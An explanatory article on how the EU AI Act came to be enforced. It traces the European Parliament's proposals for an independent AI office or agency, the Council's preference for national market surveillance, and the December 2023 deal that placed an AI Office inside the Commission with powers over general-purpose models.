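# The European Parliament's push for a central EU AI agency in the AI Act negotiations

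## How was the AI Act to be enforced before Parliament changed the text?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 and planned to leave most enforcement to authorities in the member states. In 2022 and 2023, the European Parliament tried to add a central EU body that would be independent of the Commission and have its own legal personality, so it could hold rights and duties, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. National governments resisted. The deal of December 2023 instead created an AI Office inside the Commission with power over general-purpose AI models, and left enforcement for most other AI systems to the member states.

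### What the Act regulates and how the EU made it

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems into three levels of risk (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021, *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*). It banned a few uses outright, including some kinds of social scoring. It allowed "high-risk" systems on the market only if they met requirements such as those on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. These systems included safety components of products like machinery and medical devices, and listed uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Most other systems had few or no duties, though chatbots had to tell people they were dealing with a machine. Rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems, were added during the negotiations. In the final Act, the most powerful of these models carry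 extra duties on testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The law presumes a model is in this class once the computation used to train it reaches a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024, *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*).

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, then amend the proposal and must both approve the same text. In Parliament, a rapporteur drafts the amendments and leads the negotiations. The AI Act had two co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. The Council agrees its own negotiating position, the "general approach", and the two sides settle their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. For the AI Act, the Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament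 followed in June 2023. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets both texts beside the Commission's original. The Commission had proposed the Act as a regulation, which applies directly across the EU, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted. Every country would therefore have the same rules, but it was still undecided who would enforce them.

### The Commission's plan of April 2021

The European Commission modelled its proposal on EU product safety law, in which manufacturers check their own products and national inspectors monitor the market afterwards. Each member state would name one or more authorities for the Act and pick one as its national supervisory authority. That authority would normally also do the market surveillance, which means checking systems on the market and ordering corrections or withdrawals. No country would have to set up a new authority. Financial supervisors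 would oversee the AI systems that banks use, and medical device inspectors would check the AI in medical devices. For police systems, a country could choose its data protection authority or whichever body already supervised the police. The Commission estimated that this would take between 1 and 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on what a country already had.

Enforcement would start with providers, the companies that develop AI systems. Most providers of the listed high-risk systems would assess their own compliance without an outside examiner, then enter their systems in a public database run by the Commission. Providers would have at most 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to the authority of the country where it happened.

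The plan then relied on Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. An inspector who suspected a risk would evaluate the system, with full access to its training data and, where necessary, its source code. If the system broke the rules, the authority would order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company failed to act, the authority would provisionally ban the system from the national market and had to notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objected within three months, the ban stood and the other countries had to take matching action. If any of them objected, the Commission had nine months from the notification to decide whether the ban was justified, and its decision bound every member state.

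This procedure gave the Commission real influence, but only after a national authority had acted. The proposal did not let the Commission open a case against an AI company itself. If a national regulator did nothing, the Commission had no measure to review. Its main recourse would have been to sue the member state under the EU treaties, which would have been a slow way to remove an AI system from the market.

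Member states would also write their own penalty rules, within common ceilings. Fines could reach €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for using a banned practice or breaking the rules on data, and €20 million or 4 per cent for most other breaches. The ceiling for misleading an authority was €10 million or 2 per cent. In some countries the courts would impose the fines.

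The Commission's proposal placed an AI Board above the national authorities. Its members were the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Board could share good practice, issue opinions and help to prepare guidance. It could not investigate a company, settle a dispute between two regulators or fine anyone, and the proposal gave it no legal personality. The Commission would chair the Board, call its meetings and prepare its agenda, and the Board could not adopt its rules of procedure without the Commission's consent.

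In June 2021 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published a joint opinion on the plan (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). They objected that the Commission's role in the AI Board clashed with the need for a European body "independent from any political influence". They wanted the Board to act on its own initiative, to have "sufficient and appropriate powers" and to have a clearer legal status. They also noted that the draft did not require the national supervisory authorities to be independent. The two bodies had an interest in the matter, since they also recommended giving the national supervisory role to data protection authorities, but their reading of the Board's powers was accurate.

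### What a central body can look like

EU law offers several ways to put supervision at the centre, and they differ in who takes the decision that a company feels.

| Form | Example | Own legal personality? | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | The Article 29 Working Party, the forum of data protection authorities until 2018 | No | None; it gave opinions |
| Body of national regulators that settles disputes | The EDPB, its successor | Yes | Indirect; it binds the national authority, which then decides against the company |
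| EU agency | The European Securities and Markets Authority | Yes | Registers, inspects and fines credit rating agencies |
| The Commission itself | The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | No; it acts for the EU, which has one | Investigates and fines the largest platforms |

The table also shows that legal personality settles little by itself. A body that has it can hire staff, rent offices and defend its decisions in court, while a committee without it depends on a host institution to do these things. But the power to investigate or fine must come from a separate article of the law, and the Commission, which has no legal personality apart from the EU's, is among the strongest enforcers in Europe. Legal personality doesn't guarantee independence or resources either. The EDPB has it and still gets its secretariat from the EDPS. Who appoints the director and who sets the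 budget probably matter more.

An EU agency has its own legal personality, management, budget and staff, but its role can be modest or large. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) outlines four possible roles for a European AI agency (coordinator, analyser, developer and investigator) and counts the EDPB as a coordinator. According to Novelli and colleagues, the Commission has less control over an arm's-length agency, and less part in its day-to-day management, than it has with one of its own departments. They favour combining a Commission department with one or more agencies.

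### The GDPR's lead-authority system

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since May 2018, is the usual reference point in arguments about central enforcement in the EU. It too relies on national regulators, but in cross-border cases the lead authority is the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. That country is Ireland for Google, Meta and Apple, and Luxembourg for Amazon. A complaint about Facebook filed in Paris therefore goes to the Irish regulator, which investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) votes on the disputed points, and the lead authority must follow its decision.

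Critics say this system causes delay, because a single regulator with a queue of large cases holds up enforcement for the whole EU. They also say it allows forum shopping, in which a company settles where it expects the most lenient or the slowest regulator. Parliament itself complained in a March 2021 resolution that cases referred to Ireland in 2018 had not even reached the draft decision stage. In WhatsApp's case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry in December 2018 and circulated a draft two years later, proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, the EDPB told the Irish regulator to raise the fine, and in September 2021 it was set at €225 million. The central check worked, but only after the lead authority had produced a draft.

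The Irish regulator disputes claims of a logjam. According to its own statistics, by the end of 2021 it had concluded 65 per cent of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead authority since May 2018. The campaign group Irish Council for Civil Liberties had reported in September 2021 that 98 per cent of major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Both figures can be right, because the regulator counted all complaints, including the many it settled amicably, while the campaigners counted big cases that should have ended in a formal decision. The regulator also argues that large investigations take time because companies have a right to be heard and will challenge any shortcut in court.

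Forum shopping is harder to prove. Facebook chose Dublin for its international headquarters in 2008, a decade before the GDPR applied. Low corporate tax is enough to explain many of these locations, though a lenient regulator may still be a reason to stay.

The Commission's AI plan let any market surveillance authority act against a system on its own market, rather than relying on a lead authority. One slow regulator therefore could not have blocked the rest, but the 27 authorities might duplicate each other's work or each wait for another to start. The EDPB and EDPS asked for a single point of contact for each AI system. For organisations active in more than half of the member states, they suggested that the AI Board choose the responsible national authority. That would have brought back a lead authority, but one chosen by regulators rather than determined by the company's address.

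### Who had asked for an EU agency before 2022

Parliament had raised the idea of an agency well before the Commission wrote its proposal. In February 2017, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. The agency would have supplied public authorities with technical, ethical and regulatory expertise, and MEPs had wanted it to have a proper budget and staff when they discussed it in committee. The Commission does not have to follow such requests but must give its reasons if it refuses, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) noted.

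Two years later, Parliament asked for something much closer to a regulator. Its February 2019 resolution, *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, called on the Commission and the member states to consider a "European regulatory agency" for AI and algorithmic decision-making. The agency would have classified algorithms by risk, investigated suspected breaches of human rights, and audited impact assessments to approve or reject proposed uses in highly sensitive areas such as private health care. The resolution passed by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions, but it covered all of AI industrial policy, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members cared about the agency.

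Support for the idea then weakened. In spring 2020 Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, drafted a report on AI ethics that again proposed a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence, according to eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*. The agency would have set common criteria for assessing high-risk technologies, and national bodies would have carried out the assessments. Four political groups, including the centre-right EPP, the largest group, and the liberal Renew Europe, questioned the proposal at the first committee discussion in May, according to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* (2020). García del Blanco offered to revise the draft if the objection was about the agency's added value rather than saving money. An amendment that Parltrack lists from later that month would have deleted even the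 reminder that Parliament had asked for an agency in 2017.

By October 2020, the text no longer requested a new agency. The committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), asked the Commission to find "the most appropriate solution" for coordination. It named existing bodies that might help, including the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the EDPS, and suggested a centre of expertise. The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. According to Parliament's summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), each member state would designate an independent public body to monitor compliance, and the Commission or existing or newly designated EU bodies would coordinate.

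Parliament's 2020 resolution was its most detailed request for an AI law before the Commission proposed one. The enforcement system it requested was close to what the Commission then proposed, with national supervisors and coordination from Brussels. The resolution is therefore evidence against the view that Parliament already wanted an agency. Stix, writing after the Commission had published its proposal, held that view, citing the resolutions of 2017 and 2019, and thought an agency likely within ten years.

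## What central body did Parliament propose, and how much power would it have had?

In September 2022, while Parliament was preparing its amendments to the AI Act, the Legal Affairs Committee revived the idea of a stronger central body. Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, led the committee's work, but it could only advise the two committees in charge. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) kept the AI Board but would have made it an independent body with its own legal personality, a secretariat and "sufficient resources and skilled personnel". The Commission would have shared the chair with a representative of the member states, and the Board would no longer have needed the Commission's consent to adopt rules of procedure.

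The committee also wanted the Board to settle disputes between countries. A new Article 59a would have put each cross-border case under a lead authority, from the country where the AI provider or the organisation using the system had its central administration. The authorities would first try to agree. If they seriously disagreed, the lead authority would refer the case to the Board, which would have three months to issue a binding decision. This system, including the rule on the lead authority, was similar to the GDPR's. The committee doubted that the system would be enough, and wanted the Commission to consider within three years of the Act's application whether the EU needed an agency. Two years earlier, the EPP had been among the groups that questioned the idea of an agency.

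### The office of November 2022

The co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had not settled on a design by autumn 2022. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2022), a draft dated 21 October, still calls the central body the "[AI Board/Office]". In November they chose the office. The Commission's own AI Office later reflected the same idea of EU-level governance (ERA Portal Austria, 2024).

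Parliament proposed an AI Office that would have replaced the AI Board and had its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, a summary of a Euractiv news report. The office would have been independent but accountable to Parliament and the Council. The summary described it as "a little short of a new EU agency".

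The office's strongest power would have been settling disputes between national authorities. If they seriously disagreed about which of them was competent to enforce the Act in a case, the office would have had three months to make a binding decision. The Legal Affairs Committee had proposed the same deadline, but the office's power seems to have been narrower than in the committee's version, because it covered who would handle a case and not whether the company had broken the law.

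The office's other tasks were mostly advisory, and none of the reported tasks involved inspections or fines. The office would have trained national officials, supplied technical expertise, and given opinions on technical standards and on sandboxes, the controlled environments in which companies test new systems. It could have proposed changes to the Act's definition of AI. It would have reported every year on how the law was working and consulted businesses and civil society twice a year.

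Even this modest office faced budgetary objections. Conservative MEPs had opposed an AI agency on those grounds before, and Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* reported that member states had also resisted one.

### The cut of February 2023

Three months later, the co-rapporteurs scaled back the office. MEPs held a long negotiating session on 15 February 2023, and on 24 February Benifei and Tudorache circulated new drafts that took up the feedback, as IAPP's *Co-rapporteurs circulate latest AI Act compromises* (2023) also recorded. Bertuzzi (2023), in *AI Act*, reported for Euractiv that they had "significantly downsized" the office. Bertuzzi's own interpretation was that they did so "possibly" because of concerns about a lack of resources.

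The new drafts split binding decisions between the Commission and Parliament's AI Office. The Commission would settle disagreements between countries about systems that broke the Act and created significant risks, while the office would decide on systems that followed the Act but were still dangerous. Bertuzzi called this an inconsistency and thought it came from the political negotiations. The Commission's own 2021 proposal had already let it rule on objections to a national ban, so MEPs were in effect giving it back the more common of the two types of dispute.

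The office also gained the tasks of supporting joint investigations and setting up a European pool of experts. The pool was easy to add because the Council had already accepted the idea in its own text. In May, before the committee vote, Agence Europe reported that the office was still in the compromise.

### The structure in June 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It proposed an AI office that would be "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality and a seat in Brussels. The office would have had a management board, a secretariat under an executive director, and an advisory forum.

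Each country's national supervisory authority would have had one seat and one vote on the management board. The Commission, the EDPS, the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency would have had seats but no votes. The board would have elected its chair from among the voting members, adopted the budget, and appointed or dismissed the executive director. Excluding the Commission from voting and from the chair largely addressed the data protection authorities' complaint about political influence over the AI Board.

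The office would have been independent of the Commission but not of the member states. According to recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the member states would provide "strategic direction and control" of the office through the management board. Regulators, not ministers, would have held the votes, and Parliament also required those regulators to take no instructions from anyone. But the arrangement had an obvious weakness, because the office was supposed to ensure consistent enforcement yet would have answered to a board of 27 national authorities, including any that were slow or lenient.

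The executive director would have run the secretariat and represented the office abroad, without taking instructions from any government. Parliament and the Council could have called the director to hearings, and the EU's rules on public access to documents would have applied to the office. The advisory forum would have included industry, start-ups, trade unions and employers, civil society and academics, with permanent seats for the three European standards organisations. It would have met at least four times a year and published an annual report, but its opinions would not have been binding.

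### Foundation models and large training runs

Parliament listed nineteen tasks for the office, many beginning with verbs such as "support", "contribute" and "assist". The most original tasks concerned foundation models, Parliament's term for large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The office would have monitored these models and held regular meetings with their developers about compliance, which national authorities could attend. The Legal Affairs Committee had asked for almost the same oversight of general-purpose AI in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

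The office would also have monitored the training of new models. It would have issued guidelines on how big a training run had to be to count as "large", kept a record of known large runs, and reported each year on the development and spread of foundation models, with policy options for dealing with the risks. It would have worked with the European authorities on benchmarking to develop ways to measure what the models could do.

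These tasks could have made the office a useful source of expertise at a time when few national regulators had staff who understood such models. But the articles that set it up gave it no power to demand documents from a developer. It could have recorded the training runs it knew about, but to learn of others it would have depended on companies volunteering information or national authorities passing it on. If talks with a developer revealed a breach, the office would have had to leave any fine to a national authority.

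### Who would have taken the decisions

The table shows who would have taken the main enforcement decisions under the June 2023 text. It leaves out special cases such as medical devices and police systems, for which other national authorities had a role.

| Decision | Who would have taken it | Role of Parliament's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a company or its training data | National supervisory authority | Coordinates joint investigations |
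| Fining a company, including a foundation model developer | National supervisory authority | Advises on guidelines and receives a yearly report |
| Choosing the lead authority when the rule is unclear | The national authorities, by consensus | Mediates |
| Upholding or rejecting a national ban on a system that breaks the Act | The Commission, if it or another authority objects | Receives notice of the ban |
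| Upholding or rejecting a measure against a system that follows the Act but is dangerous | Unclear: the office or the Commission | Decides or advises |

Parliament strengthened the national authorities more than the central body. It gave them the power to make unannounced inspections and to obtain and reverse-engineer samples of high-risk systems. It raised the maximum fine for banned practices to €40 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For most other breaches, including those by foundation model developers, it halved the Commission's proposed maximum to €10 million or 2 per cent.

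Joint investigations came closest to central enforcement. A national authority could have asked its counterparts to join one if it suspected a widespread infringement across the EU, or if a system or model was likely to affect at least 45 million people (about a tenth of the EU's population) in more than one country. Parliament's AI Office would have coordinated them, but Article 66a left all investigation powers with the national authorities. The office could not have started one itself, and the article did not require the other authorities to take part.

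Parliament kept the Commission's procedure for national bans but tried to speed it up. Other authorities would still have had three months to object to a ban, but the Commission would have had to decide within three months instead of nine. Both periods began when the ban was notified, so an objection on the last day would have left the Commission no time to consider it. The deadlines for banned practices made more sense, with 30 days to object and 60 days to decide.

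The one binding decision that MEPs had left to the office in February was also badly drafted. It concerned systems that followed the Act but still posed a serious risk. Under Article 67(4), the Commission would evaluate the national measure and the office would decide whether it was justified, but the next paragraph had the Commission communicate "its decision" to everyone concerned. A company that wanted to challenge the decision could not have been sure which body had made it.

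### The lead authority and a worked example

Parliament kept Article 59a but reversed its main rule. In a case involving several countries, the lead authority would be that of the country where the infringement took place, rather than where the company was based, as under the GDPR. This removed much of the incentive for forum shopping, because a company cannot easily choose where its system will cause harm. But software can break the law in many places at once, so a foundation model sold throughout the EU could have had 27 lead authorities. Under Article 59a, the authorities had to cooperate and seek consensus, but they had no deadline and no way to resolve a deadlock.

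Suppose an Austrian company sells a program that ranks job applications, and employers in Belgium and Portugal use it. Older applicants in both countries find that it rejects them unfairly. The Belgian authority blames poor training data and wants the program off the market, but the Portuguese authority sees no breach. Each authority believes it should lead the case.

Under the November 2022 version, Parliament's AI Office would have had three months to decide which authority was competent. If it had chosen Belgium, Portugal would have had to accept the choice, and the Belgian authority could have continued its investigation. As far as the reported text shows, the office would not have ruled on whether the program was lawful.

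The June 2023 version would have worked differently:

1. The applicants complain to their own national authorities, under a new right that Parliament added to the Act.
2. The authorities look for a lead. The applicants suffered the harm in Belgium and Portugal, but the company may have made its mistakes with the data in Austria, and Article 59a does not settle which place counts. The office can mediate but cannot impose an answer.
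3. The Belgian authority can still act on its own territory. It evaluates the program and gives the company at most fifteen working days to correct it.
4. If the company does not comply, Belgium provisionally bans the program and notifies the Commission, the office and the other authorities.
5. Portugal objects, and the Commission decides. If it upholds the ban, every country must take the program off its market. If it rejects the ban, Belgium must lift it.

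The Commission would therefore have made the final decision on the ban, not the independent office. A joint investigation would probably have been unavailable too, because a hiring program used in two countries is unlikely to affect 45 million people.

If neither authority had acted, the office could not have opened a case in their place. But if an authority failed to handle the applicants' complaint, or gave them no news of it within three months, they could have gone to court in that authority's country. The Commission's 2021 proposal gave individuals no such right, so this change may have helped someone facing a passive regulator more than the office would have.

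### The arguments inside Parliament

Tudorache defended the design in the plenary debate on 13 June 2023, the day before the vote. According to the official record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), he described a "coherent governance structure" that would consolidate the digital single market and give member states the tools and support they needed for enforcement. He wanted to ensure that "we do not repeat some of the mistakes we have done with GDPR". He argued that in five or ten years this structure would allow Europe to deal with the rapid evolution of AI.

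Voss drew the same lesson from the GDPR and insisted that the rules must be the same in practice throughout the EU. Deirdre Clune, speaking for the EPP, said that a regulatory oversight body would help build public trust in AI. Thierry Breton, the Commission's internal market commissioner, also welcomed governance among other additions in Parliament's text. Benifei went through the main points of Parliament's position in his opening speech but did not mention the office.

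Tudorache's comparison with the GDPR was only partly right. The new rule on lead authorities dealt with the concentration of cases in one or two countries. But Parliament's AI Office would have been weaker than the EDPB when regulators disagreed over whether a company had broken the law. The EDPB can settle such disputes under the GDPR with a binding decision, and MEPs had given up the equivalent power in February.

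Parliament never fully answered the budget objection. It wrote that the office should be "adequately funded and staffed", but the articles setting it up specified no budget or number of posts. The pool of experts partly addressed the objection, since countries could have shared scarce specialists instead of each hiring their own. Otherwise, if Bertuzzi was right about the reason for the February cut, MEPs dealt with the cost by giving the office less to do, which also weakened the case for a separate body.

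### An agency later

The office would have had the main features of an EU agency, but MEPs did not regard it as a full one. Recital 76 stated that if the office proved insufficient to ensure the Act was applied consistently and enforced efficiently across borders, "the creation of an AI agency should be considered". Recitals are not binding, but Parliament backed this one with two reviews in Article 84.

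Two years after the Act began to apply, the Commission would have had to evaluate whether the office had enough power and whether to "upgrade" it with more resources and stronger enforcement powers. After five years it would have had to assess the whole enforcement system and, where appropriate, propose changes, including an agency if one was needed to address the shortcomings. The Legal Affairs Committee had wanted the question of an agency answered within three years. Under both timetables the Commission would have judged whether to create a body that might take over some of its own powers, and Parliament could not have introduced the necessary law without the Commission.

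## Why did the Council keep enforcement national, and what did the December 2023 deal settle?

The Council fixed its position before Parliament had one. National ambassadors backed the text unanimously on 18 November 2022 and ministers adopted it on 6 December, while MEPs were still working on the first version of Parliament's AI Office. Governments were therefore responding to the Commission's 2021 plan rather than rejecting Parliament's office, and they asked how much help their own regulators would need to carry out that plan.

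In June 2022, shortly before it took over the Council's Presidency, which rotates between countries every six months, the Czech government asked the other member states how the AI Act should be enforced. Its paper, the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), listed four options that governments could combine, none of which was an independent agency. They could keep the draft as it was, add shared testing facilities and a central pool of experts, strengthen the AI Board, or let the Commission investigate companies itself in exceptional circumstances.

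### The general approach of December 2022

Governments adopted the testing facilities, the experts and the stronger AI Board, but left out direct investigations by the Commission. The general approach in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) gave each member state one representative on the Board for a three-year term, and one of these representatives would chair it. The Commission, which had given itself the chair in 2021, could attend but not vote. The Board could give opinions on its own initiative and support cross-border investigations if the authorities concerned agreed.

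The Council of the EU said in a press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), that these changes aimed to give the Board "greater autonomy". The digital rights group CDT also thought they substantially strengthened the Board's role. But the autonomy was from the Commission, and the Board still had no binding powers over companies or regulators. The Council addressed the data protection authorities' complaint about the Commission's influence by giving member states control of the Board. Their representatives could come from any public body, including a ministry, whereas Parliament later reserved the votes in its proposed office for regulators.

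The Council deleted the single national supervisory authority. Each country would instead name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves the outside examiners that certify some high-risk systems. It could choose "any kind of public entity" for these roles. Financial supervisors would normally oversee the AI that banks use in their financial services, but a country could give this job to another authority if it had good reason and ensured coordination.

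The Council kept the Commission's power to rule on contested national bans. It left the Commission's nine-month deadline in place for most cases but cut it to 60 days for banned practices, as Parliament later did.

### The Council's reasons

The Czech paper contains the best argument for national enforcement. The Presidency conceded that enforcing some EU rules online "might have proved challenging", but argued that the AI Act worked differently because the authority in the country where people used a system could open a case itself. This was a fair answer to fears of repeating the GDPR's bottlenecks, but it did not help a country whose authority lacked the staff or skills to act.

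The Council also trusted the existing system. In October and November 2023 the Spanish Presidency described the EU's market surveillance as "well-functioning" and wanted to preserve it for AI systems, but it gave no evidence for this description in the November note. Market surveillance authorities had long experience with unsafe products such as machinery, but much less with harms such as discrimination against older applicants by a hiring program.

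Cost and administrative freedom were also documented reasons. The Czech paper warned that moving enforcement to a central level required careful thought about "practical and budget implications", and reported that some countries wanted flexibility for national law. The general approach let each government organise supervision to suit its own "organisational characteristics and needs". A country that already had a capable telecoms or consumer regulator could therefore avoid building a new authority or merging old ones.

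The argument from sector expertise is only partly documented. The Council of the EU wrote that financial supervisors should oversee banks' AI to keep enforcement coherent with financial law, and that they could fit the new checks into their existing procedures. The further claim that a bank supervisor understands credit scoring better than a new AI body would is an inference from those reasons, though a small one.

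Governments may also have wanted to keep control over police and migration. This is a plausible inference, but the Czech paper mentioned neither in its discussion of governance. Under the general approach, governments could choose the existing supervisors of their police, border, asylum and judicial authorities to check the AI those authorities used. The text also protected sensitive operational data and excluded national security from the Act. Governments that wanted this much discretion were unlikely to welcome a supervisor in Brussels. The final Act reduced that discretion by letting a body other than the data protection authority supervise police AI only if it meets the same conditions of independence.

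Some governments shared Parliament's worries. According to the Czech paper, several feared that national authorities would lack the capacity and know-how to enforce the rules. In October 2022, the *Non-paper on AI governance* from Belgium, Bulgaria, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia called for stronger governance at EU level. The five countries wanted a permanent support service, at the AI Board or the Commission, to help national authorities with technical assessments and legal interpretation. They also wanted continuous monitoring of systemic risks from AI, modelled on the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the financial system. They warned that governance structures "tend to last" and would be hard to reform later. But they did not ask for an independent agency, and they supported the Czech timetable for a deal within the Council by the end of the year.

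### How general-purpose AI changed the bargain

Neither side's opening position gave a central body the power to fine the developers of general-purpose AI. The Council's position covered general-purpose AI *systems*. It left the Commission to decide later, through an implementing act, which high-risk requirements would apply to them. An implementing act is a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of national representatives, so governments would keep the final say. Parliament wrote duties for foundation models directly into the law but left the fines to national authorities.

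Parliament's rules created a new problem for the Council because a model that thousands of companies build into their products has no natural supervisor in each country, unlike a high-risk system in a hospital or bank. The 27 national authorities might all have investigated the same model. The Spanish Presidency, which led the negotiations for the Council from July 2023, began to look for a way to supervise these models centrally while leaving national supervision of everything else in place.

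The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to ambassadors dated 17 October 2023, gives the first outline of the AI Office. The Commission would host the office, which should be "presented as a self-standing organisation" and have its own online presence. The Presidency's model was the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a part of the Commission that helps enforce the Digital Services Act. The proposed office would therefore have looked separate but legally remained part of the Commission.

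The Presidency suggested that levies on the developers of very capable models could pay for the extra staff. Parliament's negotiators opposed funding the office through a management fee, according to *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), a summary of the October trilogue by the law firm Morgan Lewis. This left the EU budget as the obvious source of money, although a levy might have given the office an income independent of the yearly budget negotiations.

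Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the Presidency went further on 7 November and proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate breaches of certain foundation-model duties, either after a complaint or on its own initiative. The Commission could demand access to a model and impose sanctions. For "high-impact" models, it would also have to use red teams, groups of testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

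### The Presidency's note of 28 November 2023

Three weeks later the Presidency asked the ambassadors to accept a complete design for enforcement. Under its note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), national authorities would keep market surveillance of AI systems, with the AI Board as their coordination platform. The Commission would have "exclusive powers" over general-purpose AI models and would entrust the work to an AI Office inside the Commission.

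The Presidency's one stated reason for housing the office in the Commission was that this would "ensure the most effective use of resources". In October it had explained more fully that the Commission already had administrative staff, technical experts and links to EU computing and testing facilities, and that a new body would add set-up costs. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns only cost. In the note, the Presidency did not discuss whether a regulator inside the Commission would be independent enough, although independence was the main reason for having a separate body.

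The office's identity mattered little in the draft articles. Many of them give a power to the "[Commission/AI Office]", with the choice still open in square brackets. They were also written on the assumption that the Commission would create the office by its own decision and remain free to reorganise it, so Parliament and the Council would not have to found a new body.

The note does not explain why governments should accept central power over models after refusing it for other systems. The most likely reason is that they would give up little. National authorities were not yet supervising models under the AI Act, so none had to hand over existing cases or staff. The draft also limited the heavier duties to a small group of models, those with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU or trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations. That compute threshold was ten times the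 one in the final Act.

Governments also secured a role in the new system through the Board. The Commission's AI Office would have to consult the Board before evaluating a model, and the Board would give opinions on warnings from a new panel of scientists. The Presidency also asked ambassadors two questions that mattered for Parliament: whether they accepted the new structure, and whether each country could name one market surveillance authority as a single point of contact. The ambassadors approved the revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*.

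### The trilogue of 6–8 December

The final talks began on Wednesday 6 December, with a first session that lasted 22 hours. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that the negotiators had provisionally agreed on foundation models and the office by the end of that session. The office would come under the Commission and "could have its own budget line". The negotiators spent much of Friday on police use of facial recognition and the list of banned practices, so Parliament's proposal for an independent body was not what prolonged the talks.

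The dispute over models had threatened the office more directly. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules, with no sanctions at first, which would have left a central enforcer with very little to enforce. The provisional deal kept the codes as a supplement to binding duties.

Agence Europe also reported that the office would be "made up of the relevant national competent authorities", but Commission staff run it, and national representatives sit on the AI Board instead.

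The Commission was willing to house the new AI Office. On the night of the deal, Breton announced in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023) that enforcement would consist of national market surveillance and a new AI Office "in my services in the European Commission". His statement is dated 8 December, while the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* dates the agreement to 9 December. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024.

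### The Commission's decision of January 2024

Before the Act became law, the Commission set up the office by a decision of 24 January 2024, which took effect on 21 February. *Next steps for the AI Office* (2024), a set of Commission slides shown to national officials, places the office in DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, and under that department's management plan. The Commission estimated that the office would need 100 full-time staff.

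The separate budget line survived. After a joint statement by Parliament and the Council, the Commission created one within the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The line covers the office's staff, administration and operations. It lets Parliament and the Council see what the office costs when they negotiate the EU's yearly budget, and makes it harder for the Commission to move the money elsewhere unnoticed, but it does not make the office independent.

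### The governance articles as adopted

Under Article 64, the Commission develops the EU's AI expertise "through the AI Office". The Act defines any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The office therefore has no powers separate from the Commission's, and a company that challenges a decision has to sue the Commission.

Articles 65 and 66 set up the AI Board much as the Council had designed it. Article 67 adds an advisory forum, which the Presidency had taken from Parliament's text. The Commission appoints the forum's members, and the list of groups to be represented no longer mentions trade unions. Article 68 creates the scientific panel, whose experts must be independent of AI companies. Article 69 lets national authorities call on these experts, sometimes for a fee. Article 70 lets each country appoint several authorities but requires it to name one as the single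 point of contact.

Articles 88 to 94 describe how the Commission can take action against a model developer. A case may start with the AI Office's own monitoring, a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model using a programming interface or its source code. It can then require the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. The developer has the right to be heard.

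Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with €200 million under Parliament's text. As adopted, the Act applied the duties for models from August 2025 and let the Commission enforce them from August 2026.

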